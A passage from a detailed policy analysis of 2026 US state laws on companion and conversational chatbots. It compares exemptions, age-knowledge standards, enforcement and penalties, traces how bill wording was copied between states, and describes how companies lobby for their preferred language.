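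The critics have a stronger case on Meta AI, because many people use it inside WhatsApp, Instagram or Messenger. WhatsApp carries conversations between people and does not primarily simulate them, so it is not a conversational AI service, and the chatbot inside it is exempt. The wording makes no exception for companions, so a flirtatious character inside a messaging app would also be exempt. The exemption would not cover the same character in its own app, and it does not cover Meta AI's own app or ChatGPT on OpenAI's app or website.

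Some exemption of this kind seems reasonable, because without one a photo editor with a small chat window might have to run a crisis protocol and publish notices to minors. But the exemption need not be as wide as Nebraska's, as Colorado's bill shows. The bill began with Nebraska's wording, according to the Colorado General Assembly. The version that passed the House, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026), had eleven exemptions but none for embedded features. On 5 May a Senate committee restored the exemption but excluded software "designed to simulate emotional companionship or encourage emotionally dependent interaction" and features of social media platforms.

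The Senate amended the bill again three days later. The attorney general's draft rules still refer to the exemption and its companionship test, so at least that limit survived. Under the draft, the department would consider whether users can give the chatbot a name or backstory, whether it remembers past conversations, and whether the company failed to address the chatbot's tendency to agree too much with users. It would also consider whether the company tests its safeguards and fixes the weaknesses it finds. A company could therefore lose the exemption because of careless testing as well as product design.

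The table applies the exemptions to common products. For Colorado it uses the Senate committee's wording.

| Product | Nebraska | Colorado | Hawaii |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini app | Covered | Covered | Only if it simulates a relationship in all the listed ways |
| Gemini in Gmail | Exempt | Probably exempt | Unlikely to be covered |
| Gemini in Google Search | Probably exempt | Probably exempt | Unlikely to be covered |
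| Meta AI in WhatsApp | Exempt | Depends on whether WhatsApp is a social media platform | Same test as the Gemini app |
| Meta AI's own app | Covered | Covered | Same test as the Gemini app |
| ChatGPT app and website | Covered | Covered | Same test as the Gemini app |
| Character.AI | Covered | Covered | Probably covered |

Hawaii has no embedded-feature exemption, so a company cannot avoid its law by putting a companion chatbot inside a larger app. Nebraska has one, so a company with a companion chatbot could add a social feed and claim that its characters are now a feature of a social network. The claim would probably fail while most people still used the app for the characters, because the app as a whole would still primarily simulate conversation. It would become more plausible as the rest of the app grew.

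### How sure a company must be about age

Three hypothetical 15-year-olds use a chatbot. Ana gave her true date of birth when she signed up. Ben claimed to be 21 but asks for help with ninth-grade biology every evening. Cara uses the chatbot without an account.

In Nebraska, a user counts as a minor only if the operator has "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that the user is under 18. Ana clearly qualifies. Ben might not, because the company can argue that a parent or tutor could ask the same questions. Cara does not qualify, no matter how young she sounds, because the special protections apply only to a "minor account holder". The crisis protocol would still cover her because it applies to everyone.

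Hawaii uses the same knowledge standard, but it defines every "user" as someone with an account or profile. On a literal reading, even the crisis protocol would not cover Cara.

Colorado requires operators to estimate users' ages rather than wait to find out. They must use "commercially reasonable methods or generally accepted methods" for both account holders and other users, according to the legislature's summary of the enacted law, so Cara is not excluded for lack of an account. The draft rules would bar operators from relying solely on a date of birth that the user enters. An inconclusive estimate would not justify treating someone as an adult.

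The draft also explains when an operator has "willfully disregarded" clear and convincing information that a user is a minor. One sign it lists is "recurring discussion of grade-level and high-school situations", which fits Ben. A company that ignored months of his biology homework would struggle to argue that it hadn't willfully disregarded his age.

Illinois's SB 316 has a constructive knowledge standard, which can treat a company as knowing that a user is a minor even if it doesn't actually know. According to NetChoice, any information, marketing inference or age assignment from any source could count as that knowledge. NetChoice objects that companies would protect themselves by collecting and analyzing more personal data about everyone, including identity information from adults. A company that deliberately collected little data would be no safer from lawsuits.

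The objection has some merit. Hawaii's legislature shared the concern and wrote in its findings that regulation should avoid requiring the collection of identity documents to verify age. Colorado's draft rules would have operators reassess users' ages using conversations, behavior and payment methods. A company has to analyze many adults' chats as well to notice that Ben is probably 15.

Advocates of a looser standard can reply that a company that already guesses users' ages for marketing should use those guesses to protect children. NetChoice's own description of SB 316 supports this reply, since marketing inferences and age assignments are information the company already has. The looser standard would also seem to give companies a reason to collect less data, because a court would have less knowledge to hold against a company that made no such inferences. This does not fully answer the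 objection, because a cautious company might still check everyone's identity.

Colorado's draft includes rules meant to limit how much privacy users lose. Operators could collect only the data they need to estimate age, could not use it for anything else unless the law required it, and should delete it once it is no longer needed. They could not make a government ID the only way to prove age. The draft also allows cryptographic methods that let users prove their age range without revealing anything else. These rules would prevent some of the data collection that NetChoice fears, but operators would still need to analyze conversations.

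### How hard a company must try

Most of the content rules do not require perfect results. Nebraska requires "reasonable measures" to prevent a chatbot from producing sexual images for minors, encouraging them to engage in sexual conduct, or role-playing an adult-minor romance. A single bad reply therefore does not prove a violation. The attorney general would have to show that the company's precautions were inadequate, probably with evidence about its testing or its competitors' practices.

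Hawaii has similar language for sexual content, but its ban on outputs that discourage minors from leaving is stricter. The operator must "not allow" such outputs, so a sensible filter that failed is not by itself a defense.

In Colorado, Camacho's floor amendment changed "reasonable" to "technically feasible" in the rule on sexual content. The new wording could favor either side. A company might say that no available filter can stop every explicit reply. The state might answer that an existing filter is feasible even if it is expensive. The word "reasonable" leaves more room to argue about cost.

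The draft rules support the stricter reading. Under them, the department would consider whether competitors already use comparable safeguards and whether the company could reduce the risk by substantially changing the product or "choosing not to deploy" it. The department would also expect the company to document the alternatives it considered. For emotional dependence, where the standard is still "reasonable measures", the department would look for tests with realistic scenarios involving minors, such as a chatbot urging a child to keep their conversations secret.

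Words about intent can matter as much. Nebraska forbids an operator to "knowingly and intentionally" program a chatbot to state "explicitly" that it is designed to provide professional mental health care. Hawaii's otherwise similar clause omits "knowingly," "intentionally" and "explicitly," so the state has less to prove.

Nebraska's ban on variable rewards, like Hawaii's, depends on the operator's intent. Colorado has a similar ban, but its draft rules suggest a way to prove intent from usage data. Under those rules, the department could consider whether the rewards make children stay longer or return more often.

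### Companies that supply the model

Many chatbot companies do not build their own AI models. A start-up might pay OpenAI or Google for access to a model, add a character and a memory system, and sell the result as a companion app. Hawaii's law does not make the model's developer liable when "an artificial intelligence system developed by a third party" breaks the rules, and the start-up is responsible instead. Google would still be responsible for its own Gemini app because it is both the operator and the developer.

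The argument for this protection is that the supplier may not know who uses the app or how the start-up has changed the model's behavior. But the supplier trained the model and could require its customers to keep certain safeguards. And if the start-up has little money, the state may have nobody else to pursue under the chatbot law.

Nebraska's clause protects a model's developer when a third-party operator builds a system to provide a chatbot service "for such developer". Read literally, this covers a contractor working for OpenAI but not the usual case, in which a start-up buys access to OpenAI's model. The legislature probably meant to cover the usual case, but a plaintiff or an attorney general could use the literal wording to argue that the developer is not protected.

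The definition of an operator can also leave some companies uncovered. Hawaii defines an operator as someone who "develops and makes available" a companion. A company that rents a finished companion and puts its own logo on it could argue that it isn't an operator because it developed nothing. Nebraska's original bill had the same phrase, but the enacted law dropped "develops", so a company that makes the service available is covered even if it didn't develop it. Colorado's law covers both companies that develop and release a chatbot service and companies that offer one to consumers.

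### Who can go to court

Families cannot sue under Nebraska's chatbot law. Only the attorney general can enforce it, although the attorney general may sue on behalf of an injured person and recover that person's actual damages. The original bill said the attorney general "shall" enforce the law, but the enacted text says "may".

Hawaii treats a violation as an unfair or deceptive business practice but rules out private suits. Its law goes further than Nebraska's, which says only that it does not create a private right to sue. In Hawaii, a violation cannot "support a private right of action under any other law". A Nebraska family suing for negligence might therefore still cite the statute as evidence of what a careful company should do, while a Hawaii family would find that harder. Neither law prevents a family from suing on ordinary grounds, such as wrongful death, and Hawaii's explicitly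 preserves duties under other laws.

California, Oregon and Washington allow private suits. But most chatbot bills leave enforcement to attorneys general, according to *Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026), a survey of proposals in February. MultiState expects private suits in Oregon and Washington to test whether some customer service bots count as companions. A shop with such a bot may therefore worry about these laws even if no attorney general would pursue it.

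NetChoice argues that private suits would lead courts to interpret technical duties differently, leaving companies unsure how to comply. It says Illinois's bill would add to the uncertainty by also letting local prosecutors across the state enforce it. NetChoice also objects to a section that preserves product liability claims, which it says would expose companies to unlimited liability for outputs nobody could foresee. But the section only keeps claims that other laws already allow, so removing it would not by itself protect a company from them.

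One weakness of leaving enforcement to the attorney general is that the office may have other priorities. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026), the final official estimate of that law's cost, projects no additional state spending or new staff. According to an earlier estimate from the Colorado General Assembly, the department would prioritize investigations within "available resources". Colorado's attorney general may still bring a major case against a large company, but the state has not budgeted for many such cases.

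### What a violation costs

Nebraska's penalties start at $1,000 per violation and are capped at $500,000 per operator. LB 1185 had the same figures when Senator Eliot Bostar introduced it, and Google testified in favor of it, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *LB1185* (2026). An operator would reach the cap after 500 violations at the minimum penalty, or after 50 if a court imposed $10,000 for each.

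The act does not define what counts as a single violation. Suppose each child who never sees the required AI notice counts as one, and an operator has 20,000 such users in Nebraska. The minimum penalty would be $20 million without the cap, but the cap reduces it to $500,000, or $25 per child. That is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year, but it could bankrupt a small start-up.

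The cap applies to each operator, and no provision resets it every year or with every case. A company that had already paid $500,000 could argue that later violations carry no further penalty. The attorney general could still recover actual damages and ask a court to order the company to stop, since the cap limits only civil penalties. The farm-data law in the same bill has no cap. A company that sold farmers' data without consent 1,000 times would owe $1 million, twice the maximum a chatbot operator could owe in penalties for any number of violations involving children.

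Penalties under general consumer protection law can be far larger. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties, 750 times Nebraska's cap, for misleading consumers about safety and endangering children. Hawaii's legislature cites the case in its findings.

In California and Oregon, people who sue under the chatbot laws can seek $1,000 per violation. If 500 users each proved one violation, they would recover $500,000, the same as Nebraska's maximum penalty, and 10,000 users would recover $10 million. The money would go to the users, while Nebraska's penalties go to the state. But users have to come forward and prove their cases, and few people would hire a lawyer over $1,000, so the figure matters most when many users can sue together. In a case about a child's death, actual damages would usually be far larger.

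Colorado's bill began with a penalty of $1,000 per violation. The House raised it to $5,000 and counted each prohibited output as a separate violation, so 100 explicit messages to one child would have carried a $500,000 penalty. The House version did not become law unchanged.

Healthier Colorado's *Colorado Now Has the Strongest Conversational AI Child Safety Law* (2026), a press release from a group that campaigned for the bill, puts the final penalty at $20,000 per violation with no cap. Two weeks earlier, the group had given the figure as $1,000. The figure most likely changed because the Senate removed the bill's own penalty clause, which would leave the higher general penalty in Colorado's consumer protection law. The final cost estimate mentions no special penalty, which is consistent with this explanation. At $20,000 each, 25 violations would total $500,000, the most Nebraska can charge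 an operator in penalties.

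## Where does the wording of the bills come from?

Nebraska's nineteen-word exemption for chatbots inside other apps also appears in the Arizona Legislature's *HB 2311* (2026), with "AI" in place of "artificial intelligence". Representative Rivero introduced the Arizona bill six days before Nebraska's. The first versions of bills in Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii and Idaho contain the exemption too.

States routinely copy each other's bills, because drafting one from scratch takes time and legal skill, and another state's text has usually had some scrutiny already. Most chatbot bills draw on three families of text: California's SB 243, a group of 2026 bills on "conversational AI services", and model bills from advocacy groups. Many also borrow New York's definition of a companion chatbot, whichever family they otherwise follow.

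### California's duties and New York's definition

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025) analyzes SB 243 as it stood on 28 March 2025. The bill already included its definition of a companion chatbot, a notice every three hours, a crisis protocol, and damages of $1,000 per violation for people who sue. The committee called it "author-sponsored", which in California means no outside group formally proposed it to its author, Senator Steve Padilla.

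Legislators in other states soon borrowed California's definition. *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists bills with similar definitions in seven more states: Florida, Kentucky, Missouri, Oklahoma, Tennessee, Vermont and Washington.

OpenAI also borrowed from SB 243. In December 2025 it proposed a California ballot measure that would have let voters pass a chatbot law directly. Hiltachk (2025) submitted the text, *AI Companion Chatbot Safety Act*, as the measure's official proponent. The measure mirrored SB 243, according to CalMatters (2026). OpenAI was responding to a measure from Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns on children's use of media. Critics called OpenAI's move manipulative. OpenAI and Common Sense Media later merged their proposals.

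The behavior-based definition in New York's law has spread even more widely than the duties the law imposes. In February 2026 Gluck and Fryc found versions of the definition in bills from six other states. One of those bills was California's AB 1064, which Common Sense Media wrote and Governor Newsom vetoed. Oregon, Georgia and Hawaii adopted the definition later in the year, each replacing a different definition that its bill had used earlier in the session.

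### Six bills on "conversational AI services"

The bills in the second family appeared within five weeks of each other. FastDemocracy's *artificial intelligence service; disclosures; requirements* (2026) dates Arizona's bill to 15 January 2026. Senator Bostar introduced Nebraska's LB 1185 on 21 January, and Hawaii's SB 3001 followed on 23 January. The Idaho Legislature's *S1297aa* (2026) dates Idaho's bill to 13 February. Colorado's and Georgia's bills both date from 19 February, according to PolicyRisk's *Colorado HB26-1263* (2026) and LegiPlex's *Georgia Senate Bill SB540* (2026).

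All six bills define a conversational AI service in nearly the same words and list the same six exemptions. Idaho's bill adds a seventh. The table compares four clauses in the versions legislators first introduced. It also includes Oregon's SB 1546, which is not one of the six, for comparison.

| Bill as introduced | Rewards for minors | Human-like statements to minors | Embedded-feature exemption | Cap on penalties |
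|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona HB 2311, 15 January | No "points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals" if the intent is to increase engagement | Limits on claims of sentience, emotional dependence, "romantic or sexual innuendos" and adult-minor romance | Yes | $500,000 per operator |
| Nebraska LB 1185, 21 January | Same | Same four | Yes | $500,000 per operator |
| Hawaii SB 3001, 23 January | Same | First three only | Yes, but the definition also includes embedded chatbots | $1 million per operator |
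| Oregon SB 1546, 2 February | No "system of rewards or affirmations" meant to reinforce behavior or maximize time | No such list, but a ban on misrepresenting the chatbot's identity | No | None; injured users can sue |
| Idaho SB 1297, 13 February | Same as Arizona | Same four | Yes | $500,000 per operator |
| Colorado HB26-1263, 19 February | Same as Arizona | Same four, rearranged | Yes | None |
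| Georgia SB 540, 19 February | Same as Arizona | Same four | Yes | $500,000 per operator |

The bills match most closely in the rewards clause, where all six share fifteen consecutive words, starting at "points or similar rewards". The $500,000 cap on penalties also suggests a common source, because four legislatures would be unlikely to choose the same arbitrary figure independently.

Part of the rewards clause is older than any of these bills. The March 2025 version of SB 243 would have required reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from rewarding users "at unpredictable intervals" or after a number of actions that kept changing. A second rule would have covered any other way of "encouraging increased engagement". California lawmakers dropped both rules before SB 243 became law.

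The 2026 bills bring back the words but narrow their effect. They protect only minors, and encouraging engagement is no longer a separate violation. Instead, the state must prove an intent to encourage engagement before the rule on rewards applies. Whoever wrote the clause probably drew on an early draft of SB 243 or a text based on one.

Other clauses follow California's SB 243 as enacted. The rule on sexual images in the Idaho Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1297* (2026) uses California's phrase "visual material of sexually explicit conduct". An Arizona House staff summary of HB 2311 cites the California law as background. The second family of bills therefore derives partly from the first.

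Some of the bills' new wording favors companies, including the exemptions, the penalty cap and the ban on private suits. But the new wording also adds parental tools and limits on simulated emotional dependence, and its definition covers chatbots whether or not they offer companionship.

### Shared mistakes

When two bills contain the same mistake, that is evidence of copying, because two drafters may independently write the same sensible sentence but will rarely make the same mistake. Scholars use this method to compare old manuscripts.

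All six bills restrict statements that "simulate" romantic or sexual innuendos (Colorado's uses the singular). The phrase is awkward because a chatbot makes innuendos rather than simulating them, so it is very unlikely that six drafters came up with it separately.

Five of the bills contain a second mistake, which could matter in court. They list innuendo and emotional dependence as examples of statements that would make a reasonable person believe they were talking to a human. Four of the five also list adult-minor romance. But a 14-year-old can role-play a romance with a chatbot while knowing that it is software, and a company could argue that the clause doesn't apply in that case. Colorado's drafters avoided the problem by listing romance as a form of emotional dependence instead.

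Arizona's and Idaho's bills share a smaller slip. Both include the knowledge standard in their definition of a minor, then needlessly repeat it in the rewards clause but in no other duty towards minors. Nebraska's bill doesn't repeat it.

Idaho's drafters may have worked from Arizona's bill, or both bills may draw on an unpublished text. Idaho's first draft is closer to Arizona's bill than to Nebraska's LB 525 in several places. For example, Idaho's draft and Arizona's bill both bar people from using the law to support a private suit "under any other law", which Nebraska's bill does not. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes Idaho's act as closely following Nebraska's model, but Idaho passed its act in early April, before Nebraska's governor approved LB 525.

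Comparing the bills also helps explain the puzzling words "for such developer" in Nebraska's protection for companies that supply AI models. Arizona's, Idaho's and Hawaii's bills have nearly the same clause without those three words, so somebody probably added them in Nebraska by mistake. This supports the reading that the clause should protect OpenAI when a start-up builds on its model.

In the first draft printed by the Hawaii State Legislature, the definition includes any chatbot "integrated into" a social media platform or another application, but a few lines later the standard exemption excludes any chatbot that is a feature of another application. A drafter seems to have added the first passage to a ready-made text without removing the second. The draft also takes its annual report and its "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" from SB 243.

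### Oregon's bill came later

In March 2026, the AI news site Transformer described the six bills in *Six states, one playbook* as strikingly similar to Oregon's SB 1546, which had just passed, but with new exemptions for companies. Readers could easily conclude that someone had taken Oregon's law and weakened it.

The dates don't fit that account. Oregon's bill reached the Senate on 2 February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill on artificial intelligence companions* (2026). Arizona's, Nebraska's and Hawaii's bills were public by then. Oregon's legislature passed its bill on 5 March, two weeks after the last of the six bills had appeared.

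The text supports the same conclusion. The first version, the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026), was quite different from the six. It required a notice before every response and required the chatbot to interrupt any conversation about suicide. It had no list covering sentience, emotional dependence, innuendo and adult-minor romance.

The final version from the Oregon Legislative Assembly does have that list, in the same order, and it repeats the odd idea that romance is a way of passing for human. But an editor fixed the awkward phrase, so the law now covers statements that "simulate romantic interest or are sexual innuendo". Oregon therefore borrowed this clause from the second family of bills or from the same source that family used.

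Oregon's bill also shows why shared wording is weak evidence of who supports a law. A coalition of suicide-prevention and mental health advocates promoted the bill, according to Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law* (2026). The resulting law shares a clause with bills Google supported, but it also lets injured users sue.

### How the six bills grew apart

The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 540* (2026) changed the most. It began with the embedded-feature exemption and the $500,000 cap, but the version that passed the Senate on 6 March had neither. That version also raised the maximum penalty from $1,000 to $10,000 per violation and added age verification for services that could produce sexually explicit content.

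By final passage, the bill covered "AI companion chatbots" and used New York's definition of the term. It treats a user as a minor if the operator "reasonably should have known" that the user was one, and it counts each day and each affected user as a separate violation. It also bars excessive praise and requests for gifts, much as California's SB 1119 later did. One clause left over from the bill's original wording still protects the developer of a "conversational AI service", a term that the final text from the Georgia General Assembly no longer defines.

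Hawaii made a similar switch at the last stage. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Conference Committee Rep. No. 95-26* (2026) records that the committee replaced the definition of a conversational AI service with one for "AI companion". The new definition removed the contradiction over embedded chatbots but also narrowed the bill to systems that simulate a relationship.

Arizona's bill kept its original core but got longer. The Senate's version, in the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2311* (2026), has nine exemptions instead of six. It widens the exemption for voice assistants to cover "text-activated" assistants for consumer devices, which might include one that a teenager types to on a phone. It also adds long passages against digital identity checks, including a warrant requirement for age data. Those passages look like the work of someone more worried about government surveillance than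 about chatbots. Governor Hobbs later vetoed the bill.

The original wording changed least in Nebraska and Idaho, and it has since reached Congress. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Conversational AI Services Act* (2026), a June bill, would give operators the same choice between a permanent disclaimer and a notice every three hours. It would also restrict points and rewards.

For companies that must comply, the differences between the laws may matter less than the overlap. Eichen and Leong (2026), writing for privacy professionals in June, compared twelve state laws and judged them "more alike than they are different". That is true of the basic duties, such as disclosure and crisis referrals, but less true of who can sue and which products the laws cover.

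### The advocates' model bills

The best-known model bill from advocates is the People-First Chatbot Bill, written by the Consumer Federation of America, the privacy group EPIC, and Fairplay, which campaigns against marketing to children. They announced it on 21 January 2026, the day Nebraska's bill appeared. More than 70 organizations had endorsed it by then, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026). In June, Winters, Williams and Bouffard published a revised version in *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026). Its endorsers include National Nurses United, the National Farmers Union and the Young People's Alliance.

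The central idea of EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* is that "chatbots are products, not people". In a state with this law, OpenAI could no longer defend itself by arguing that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product. Treating chatbots as products would also bring strict liability, which means a company would be liable for an injury its chatbot caused even if it had taken all reasonable care. A family would still have to prove that the chatbot caused the harm.

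The bill protects users of all ages and covers any automated system that simulates conversation. It has none of the second family's exemptions. Companies would have to:

- tell users that they are talking to a chatbot before the first output, every hour, and whenever a user asks
- stop using chat logs to target advertising
- get an adult's consent before training a model on their chats, and never train on a minor's
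- publish information about the risks of suicide, emotional dependence and compulsive use at least every quarter
- turn off design features that create an unreasonable risk of such harm for users they know, or should know, are under 18

Users could sue for $5,000 per violation of the privacy rules, but only $5,000 in total for all violations of the disclosure rules. The bill does not prescribe a crisis protocol, though nearly every enacted chatbot law does. It relies instead on the design duties and the threat of liability.

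Under the broad definition, a shoe shop with a help bot would have to publish information every quarter about the risk of emotional dependence. Legislators who worry about small businesses will probably ask for exemptions, and then they will face the same drafting problems as Nebraska and Colorado.

Winters and colleagues say their model legislation itself reuses language from enacted laws and proposed bills where possible, and they give their names and email addresses. This openness is the main difference between their model and the six bills on conversational AI services, whose common source has no named author.

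The Arizona House had a bill for each approach. HB 2737, which eight Democrats sponsored, treats chatbots as products and allows private suits with penalties of up to $5,000 per violation, according to BillTrack50 (2026). It did not advance past its second reading on 21 January. The House passed the other bill, HB 2311, on 24 February.

Colorado's sponsors combined the approaches. Most of the first draft from the Colorado General Assembly belongs to the second family, and its annual report comes from SB 243. But its rule on posing as a professional probably comes from the People-First bill, whose first edition came out four weeks before Colorado's draft. The rule covers any "term, letter, or phrase" implying that the output comes from a licensed health, legal or accounting professional or a certified financial planner. The June edition of the People-First bill has nearly the same sentence,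 with the same professions in the same order. Colorado's enacted law still restricts posing as these professionals.

Other groups have worked on individual bills. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance told Transformer that the second family of bills would be "cementing the status quo", and he pushed for an alternative in Hawaii. Jai Jaisimha, cofounder of the Transparency Coalition, which advocates for AI regulation, called the bills' knowledge standard a "technical loophole". Common Sense Media has done the most to write its own law, first with AB 1064 and then with its ballot measure.

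### What matching words can prove

The six bills almost certainly share a common source, because they contain the same mistakes and the same $500,000 figure. This evidence doesn't show who wrote the source, and at least three explanations fit it.

A company or trade association may have written a complete model bill and given it to legislators in several states. Lobbyists may instead have offered the same clauses one at a time, and each state's lawyers put them together. Or the later sponsors may have copied Arizona's bill after it became public.

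Legislators in Idaho, Colorado and Georgia could plausibly have just copied Arizona's bill, since theirs appeared about a month later. This is less plausible for Nebraska and Hawaii, where legislators would have had to find the Arizona bill, adapt it and file it within six and eight days respectively, and Hawaii's version already included several changes. Legislators in both states probably had the text before 15 January. Introduction dates are only a rough guide, because a draft can circulate for months before anyone files it.

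Transformer took the similarities as a sign of some kind of coordination. It reported that Google had supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, but neither Google nor the sponsors answered its questions about who wrote the exemptions. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade association whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had not seen any model bill, but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" when it worked with lawmakers on individual provisions. His account fits the second explanation, though he speaks for an interested party and may not have seen every draft.

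### Research on copied bills

Political scientists have developed ways to measure this kind of borrowing on a large scale. In *Text as Policy*, Fridolin Linder, Bruce Desmarais and colleagues (2020) analyzed about 500,000 state bills with an alignment algorithm from biology, where researchers use it to find similar stretches of DNA. It finds the best-matching passage in two texts by adding points for each matching word and subtracting them for each gap or mismatch. Nebraska's and Arizona's rewards clauses would score highly despite their different openings.

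Linder and colleagues checked the similarity scores against other evidence. They found that bills shared more text when the National Conference of State Legislatures had grouped them under the same policy, or when their sponsors were ideologically similar. Republicans' bills resembled those of Republicans in other states more than Democrats' bills resembled one another. The scores don't show who wrote a bill, and standard legal phrases can inflate them.

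To find out who wrote a bill, researchers need to compare it with an earlier text whose author they know. For *Copy, Paste, Legislate* (2019), reporters at USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity compared model bills from companies and interest groups with nearly a million state bills. Over eight years, legislators introduced at least 10,000 bills that were almost entirely copied from model legislation, and more than 2,100 of them became law. These are minimum figures because the method misses copies of model bills that were never published or leaked.

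In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014), Alexander Hertel-Fernandez studied which legislators used more than 1,000 model bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group of conservative state legislators and businesses. Legislators used the bills more where they had less staff and time to develop policy themselves. Conservative legislators and those with ties to business also used them more.

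The chatbot bills fit this pattern loosely. California and New York, whose legislatures have large staffs and long sessions, produced the texts that other states copied, while Idaho and Georgia borrowed theirs during sessions of about three months. Six bills are far too few to test the theory, and Colorado's sponsors rewrote much of what they borrowed.

Virginia's legislature sent two chatbot bills to a study commission, one with New York's definition and one with a test of the company's intent. The commission's report, JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), draws on published research and interviews. It concludes that policy should not distinguish "AI companions" from other chatbots that people use for companionship, because the risks come from the same technology and design. That conclusion counts against the definition that Oregon, Georgia and Hawaii had just adopted. The study delayed legislation,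 and Virginia had no new chatbot law in 2026.

### The precedent of state privacy laws

A company's draft can become state law. In 2021 Virginia became the second state, after California, to pass a broad consumer privacy law. Amazon had drafted the bill, as Jeffrey Dastin, Chris Kirkham and Aditya Kalra reported for Reuters in *Amazon wages secret war on Americans' privacy, documents show* (2021). The law gives people rights to see and delete their data, but only the attorney general can enforce it.

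Its structure resembled a Washington State bill that had repeatedly failed, and many other states then followed it. In *The State of Privacy*, EPIC and the U.S. PIRG Education Fund (2024) graded the fourteen state laws that existed by then. Nearly half received an F, and none received an A. EPIC promotes stricter privacy laws and helped write the People-First bill, so the grades reflect its view of what a good law contains. But anyone can check one of the report's main complaints, that most of these laws do not let individuals sue.

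Legislatures can still depart from the first template. Maryland's 2024 privacy law kept much of the common structure but added much tighter limits on what data companies may collect. Georgia's legislature did something similar with its chatbot bill in a single session.

The privacy case also shows that the text of a bill may not be enough to establish who wrote it. Reuters had internal Amazon documents as well as the text of the law. Without such records, a reader could have compared Virginia's law with Washington's failed bill and seen that they were related, but not that a company had written Virginia's draft.

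## How do companies get their wording into a bill?

Only a legislator can introduce a bill, so a company that wants particular wording in a law has to persuade one to include it. The company can offer a full draft, ask for changes to an existing bill, testify at hearings, or leave all of this to a trade association. It can also join a task force, work with an advocacy group, or spend money on elections. These methods are legal if the company follows lobbying and campaign finance rules, and groups that want stricter chatbot laws use most of them too.

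### Why legislators accept outside help

State legislators often work on AI with very little support. Monique Priestley, a Vermont state representative, told Axios that "one or two people in a state house" often lead the work on AI while facing some of the world's largest companies (*The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy*, 2026).

The Virginia legislature's technology research agency, the Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), has only two full-time employees. Its recent reports cover chatbots, age assurance, AI in health care, algorithmic pricing, broadband and quantum computing. Kira Allmann, its chief policy analyst, calls herself a "policy generalist" in an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *Virginia Eyes AI Chatbot Rules as Observable Risks Warrant Action*. She says that most computer scientists who work on AI go into the private sector and that companies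 hold much of the data she would need to test a policy.

Suppose a legislator wants chatbots to detect messages about suicide. She needs to know how often detection fails, whether it works on voice calls and what a better system would cost. The companies that run the chatbots know most of this, and a lobbyist who answers her questions may also suggest wording for the bill. The legislature's lawyers can tell her whether the suggested clause is legally sound, but probably not whether the company could do better than the clause requires.

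### Offering a full draft

Advocacy groups offer their drafts openly. By February 2026, legislators in Arizona and Vermont had introduced bills based on the People-First Chatbot Bill, and its drafters were talking to legislators in eight more states, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026). The consumer group Public Citizen offers a model bill and "legislative support" to any interested state lawmaker on its page *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*.

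Companies sometimes publish their proposals too. In March 2025 Google proposed a framework for age checks in app stores as an alternative to a Utah law. LexisNexis (2025) reports that under the framework, app stores would share a user's age only with developers whose apps "may be risky for minors", and only with the consent of the user or a parent. The framework would also ban personalized ads aimed at minors. If a legislator turned such a proposal into a bill, anyone could compare the two texts.

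Private drafts are much harder to document. Marjorie Connolly of The Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, told Transformer that lobbyists "supply full bill text and amendments" and then use proxy groups to create the appearance of local support. She was commenting on the six similar bills on conversational AI services, but the article includes no company draft to confirm her account. Amazon's role in Virginia's privacy law shows that companies sometimes write whole bills.

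### Negotiating amendments

A company can also ask for changes to a bill someone else has written. Its lobbyist typically meets the sponsor before a hearing, explains which clauses the company opposes and offers replacements. The sponsor may agree because the objection is sound or because a bill with powerful opponents could die in committee. The public can see what changed but often can't find out who asked for it. California's SB 243 is an exception, since JCOTS attributes the bill's exemptions for smart speakers and video games to requests from industry representatives.

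A concession in one state can also weaken bills elsewhere. New York Assembly member Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. He and his co-sponsor removed a section on independent audits that they thought had become too weak, and saved audits for another bill. Bores told Axios that legislators in other states had worried the section would become a ceiling for later audit laws. A lobbyist could have asked, for example, why Illinois needed stricter audits than New York.

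This gives companies a reason to work hard to shape the first few laws on a subject. For example, many other states have since adopted California's three-hour reminder.

### Testifying at hearings

Many legislatures let witnesses testify as neutral instead of for or against a bill. This suits a company that wants changes to a child safety bill but doesn't want to appear to oppose it. Its representative can endorse the bill's aims and then go through the clauses the company dislikes. Supporters can ask for changes too, as a Google representative did at a Hawaii House hearing in March 2026.

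The technology industry openly opposed Virginia's HB 635. The bill would have barred minors from companion chatbots capable of encouraging self-harm or having sexually explicit conversations, among other things, and required a notice every 30 minutes that the chatbot is not human. In a public comment to the Virginia House of Delegates, the trade association Chamber of Progress called the bill's rules "overbroad and inflexible" and argued that they would undermine privacy and limit access to useful tools. TechNet, another trade association, also filed a comment.

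At the hearing, the Chamber of Progress and the Northern Virginia Technology Council, a regional business group, urged more study, according to an automated summary by Citizen Portal. Eric Link, speaking for the council, objected to the bill's definitions and its private right of action. The committee postponed the bill to 2027 and asked JCOTS to study it.

The industry groups got the delay they wanted, but they may not have caused it. Allmann says concern about a December 2025 White House executive order was probably why all of Virginia's AI bills failed that session. The order raised the possibility that states with "onerous" AI laws would lose federal broadband money. Delegate Michelle Maldonado told the committee that the revised HB 635 fit within the order's exceptions, but the bill still failed.

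### Trade associations and local business groups

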